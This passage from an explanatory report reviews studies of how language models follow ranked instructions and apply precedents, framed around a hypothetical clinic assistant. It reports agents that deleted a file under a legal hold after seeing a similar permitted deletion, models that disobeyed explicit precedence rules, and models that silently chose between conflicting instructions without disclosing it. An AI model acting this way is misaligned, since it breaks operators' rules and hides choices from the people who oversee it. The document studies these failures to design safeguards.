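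Including one example that followed a different rule lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by as much as 58. Accuracy fell even when seven of the eight examples were correct. When the odd example made Qwen3-4B switch from a right answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer followed that example's rule 81 percent of the time. The odd example's position also mattered, although every example carried the same information.

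The four models were small, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and much larger models may well do better. But the clinic doesn't need a larger model for this, because once somebody has recorded which rulings apply, a few lines of ordinary code can count them or compute the weighted votes described earlier without error. The assistant then only has to read the new message and mark its factors.

### Following rank

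Developers' own rules for models rely heavily on rank, so researchers have tested it most. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, wrote 1,080 software tasks with instructions that no single reply could fully satisfy, such as five different ways to capitalize a name. They kept the wording of each instruction fixed but varied whether it came first or last, whether it appeared in the system message (which normally carries the operator's standing instructions) or a user's message, and whether other instructions appeared beside it. They ran 14 openly available models from OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen series, and scored nearly 1.9 million replies.

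Order mattered a great deal. When two conflicting lines shared one message, the first won 72 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the model. In separate messages its share fell to between 23 and 63 percent. The system message gave less protection than its rank implies. An operator's policy placed there, before everything else, won 6 to 17 percent of its conflicts with later lines in the Qwen 3 models, 12 to 42 percent in Qwen 3.5, and 63 and 76 percent in OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the same policy did better as a labeled line in a user's message, by 6 to 49 points, in every model. (The software also puts descriptions of the tools beside the system message, which may explain some of this.)

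Stating the ranks outright helps models follow them. Laddha and colleagues gave each instruction a priority number and told the models that lower numbers take priority. Among replies that followed any of the instructions, the largest Qwen 3.5 model obeyed the ranking in 76 percent, and in 95 percent when it used step-by-step reasoning. But when replies that followed neither instruction are counted as failures, no model obeyed the ranking 95 percent of the time, even with only two ranks.

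Models perform worse when there are more ranks. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 853 tasks with up to 12 levels of priority, all numbered in the prompt. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7 percent of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.4 percent. When the researchers kept the number of instructions to follow constant but went from 6 levels without conflicts to 12 levels with up to 11 conflicts, accuracy fell by 7 to 24 points.

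These scores understate how often models follow each instruction, because a model failed the whole task if it broke any instruction that should have taken priority. Coding tasks contained six such instructions on average. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 passed 60.9 percent of them, which corresponds to about 92 percent on each instruction if its errors were independent. The per-instruction rate is a better guide to the clinic, where the assistant usually faces one conflict at a time, but a clinic would still not want about one senior ruling in twelve to be overridden by mistake.

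A less obvious weakness is that the models are sensitive to how the priorities are written. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each did about 8 points worse on the coding tasks when priorities were written as scores, where the higher number wins, instead of ranks, where the lower number wins. When the scores changed slightly but their order stayed the same, the result reversed on 4 to 17 percent of tasks, though some of that may be ordinary variation between runs.

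Some recent models choose well between conflicting requests from people of different ranks. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on requests from several people in one organization. For example, a chief executive might want to halt a project while an engineer wants to continue it. The models had to list which requests to accept, and they scored 100 only if they accepted exactly the right ones. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 96.9. Others did far worse, such as GPT-5.4 at 74.4 and Llama 3 8B at 14.8.

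The models carried out accepted requests less accurately when people disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy was 94.2 percent when the requests were compatible and 86.8 percent when they conflicted. Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 86 to 62 percent. The test used invented people and requests, and it stated each person's authority. The clinic's reviewers would need their authority labeled just as clearly.

Following the highest court's latest decision also requires knowing which decisions a court has overruled. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave five models the full text of US Supreme Court decisions that explicitly overrule earlier ones, and asked which case each decision overruled. Across 236 pairs of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 73 percent correctly and GPT-5 answered 71 percent. GPT-5 answered correctly for 82 percent of the decisions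 since 1954 and 35 percent of those before 1882. Newer models probably read long opinions better, but a clinic can avoid the problem by recording which earlier rulings B's new ruling replaces when B makes it.

It is hard to say how much of this carries over to rulings. Rulings are harder in one respect, because a ruling concerns somebody else's case and the assistant has to work out whether it applies, whereas an instruction is addressed to the model and plainly applies now. A model may also give a line in a record less weight than a command, so the size of the order effects could be quite different. Developers have trained models to rank operators above users, but not to rank reviewer B above reviewer A. The success of the best models with chief executives and engineers suggests that they can use a rank stated in the prompt, but the failures suggest that a clinic should let ordinary code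 sort the rulings by rank and date. Yang and colleagues warn against assuming that written policies or software filters are enough, since the ones they tried helped some models more than others.

### Seeing which differences matter

Code can't do the whole job if the clinic wants a reconciling principle, because someone has to judge whether a difference between two cases matters. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) tested this skill with pairs of invented lawsuits, each with four factors from an established list. The models also received a chart of the legal concerns that each factor supports.

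The researchers call a difference significant if it weakens the comparison with the precedent and nothing else in the new case compensates for it. Suppose a past patient asked for confidentiality and a new one didn't, but the new patient wrote through a channel that the clinic advertises as private. This difference isn't significant, because the private channel supports the same concern for confidentiality.

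The models were very accurate at listing the differences. They were right 65 to 92 percent of the time when judging whether a lawyer could emphasize or play down a given difference. When they had to find all the significant differences in a pair, accuracy fell to between 11 and 34 percent, though an answer counted as right only if it matched the full list exactly. The models generated more reasoning text for their wrong answers than for their right ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the six models tested, so current models may do much better. The researchers computed the correct answers with a simple program. The clinic could do the same, but somebody would first have to draw the chart for its factors.

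Models can also carry over a decision from one case to another when they should distinguish the two. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model worked through ten requests, such as deleting old files. One file was under a legal hold, so deleting it was a violation. In half of the runs, the model had earlier encountered a similar file whose hold had been lifted, so deleting that file was correct.

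That correct deletion made the later violation more likely. In Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, the most affected model, the share of runs without a violation fell from 94.5 to 47.1 percent. The share fell in all 13 models, though in Qwen3.8-27B only from 100 to 98.9 percent, and in two of the models the drop could be due to chance. All 13 were open models small enough to run on a single graphics processor. In Yao's study, DeepSeek showed no such carry-over. It approved a borderline request slightly less often after approving three clear-cut requests in the same conversation than after three denials, but this difference could also be due to chance.

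The assistant could make the same mistake at the clinic. One patient withdraws a request for confidentiality, and the assistant rightly tells the doctor. The next patient has a similar problem but has not withdrawn any request, and the assistant tells the doctor again, though no reviewer ruled that it should. The assistant treated its own last decision as a precedent, which is another reason to keep its decisions out of the case base and to handle each message in a fresh conversation.

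Writing each file's status beside it removed at least 87 percent of the effect in every model Tian and colleagues tried. The clinic could likewise write the factors, such as "confidentiality requested", next to each message and ruling. The researchers also retrained the affected models on examples that pair a restricted item with a similar unrestricted one, and their runs then had almost no violations.

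### Settling conflicts without saying so

Asking people only helps if the assistant tells someone about the conflict. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models two opposing roles at once, with equal authority and no rule for choosing between them. A model might have to advise as both a buyer and a seller, or be both risk-seeking and risk-averse. They tested eight such pairs, with 20 tasks for each.

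When the researchers asked whether the two roles were compatible, the models answered no 72 percent of the time. In the tasks, only 22 percent of answers stated the conflict, while 36 percent mentioned some tension and 42 percent gave no sign of it. Of all the answers, 45 percent followed only one role and 30 percent were compromises, but 35 percent of the compromises leaned to one side. In the buyer-and-seller tasks, 62 percent of the compromises favored the buyer.

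So a user who read one of these answers would often not know that the model had made a choice, or what it had chosen. Changing how the prompt joined the two roles, for instance from "both A and B" to two separate descriptions, changed the mix of strategies about nine times as much as ordinary rewording. The researchers used another language model to classify the answers, and the models they tested were far from the strongest, so the exact percentages may not hold for other models.

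Disclosure was rarer still when models were carrying out tasks. In *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026), three open models had to act on a user's saved preference and a company's written procedure that contradicted each other. The preference might, for example, forbid changing a database without approval while the procedure required changing it at once. In 89 percent of 1,383 runs, the model disclosed nothing about the contradiction. When it acted by calling a tool, it added no text in 98.8 percent of cases. Even with an explicit rule that the procedure took absolute precedence, the two stronger models disobeyed the rule in 3 to 10 percent of runs. The rule made some results worse in the smallest model. Laddha and colleagues also used a keyword search to look for replies that flagged a conflict or hedged. They found them in at most 2.92 percent of the replies to two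 conflicting lines, though the search could have missed some.

Given the gap between 72 and 22 percent, asking the model about conflicts as a separate step before it acts may be a simple remedy. However, all eight of Lee and colleagues' pairs conflicted, so the 72 percent doesn't measure how often a model would report a conflict that isn't there. The automatic check suggested earlier is safer where the factors are on record, because it runs on every ruling whether or not the assistant notices a conflict.

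Models also have to ask the right person for missing information. Yang and colleagues tested this by having models schedule meetings, which required collecting several people's free times first. The best model, GLM-5.3, arranged a valid meeting in 80.1 percent of conversations. Its success rate fell from 85 to 75 percent when people gave only part of their availability at first. Llama 3 70B often chose a time before asking everyone. An assistant that did the same would tell the doctor before asking the fourth patient how near the danger is.

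### The experiment still to run

Researchers have tested the rules and the models separately. Morello and colleagues compared several ways of counting precedents on real court decisions, but they did the counting with ordinary code rather than a model. Yao showed precedents to models but gave them no rule for conflicts. Nobody seems to have taken one case base with known conflicts, had a model apply each of the five responses, and scored the results against what people later decided.

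A clinic with a few hundred past messages could supply the material. Its reviewers would rule on each message twice and mark the factors, as in the test with 40 old messages described earlier. The researchers would use the a fortiori test to find conflicting rulings, then write new messages that fall under them. A panel would rule on the new messages without seeing any model's answer.

For each new message, a model would receive the rulings and one of the rules, such as "follow the most senior reviewer". A program would apply the same rule to factors that people had marked. Comparing the model with the program would show whether the model followed the rule, and comparing the program with the panel would show whether the rule was good. The researchers should also shuffle the order of the rulings and swap the reviewers' names, since the tests of rank suggest that either could change a model's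 answer.

Only messages on which two rules give opposite verdicts help to compare them, and exactly one rule matches the panel on each. If one rule matches in 60 percent of those cases, researchers would need about 200 of them for an 80 percent chance of telling the result from a coin toss. The score would need a penalty for each question the assistant asks the panel, because an assistant that sent every message to the panel would agree with it perfectly. Where reviewers disagree because of their convictions, researchers would have to report how well each rule matches the reviewers on each side.
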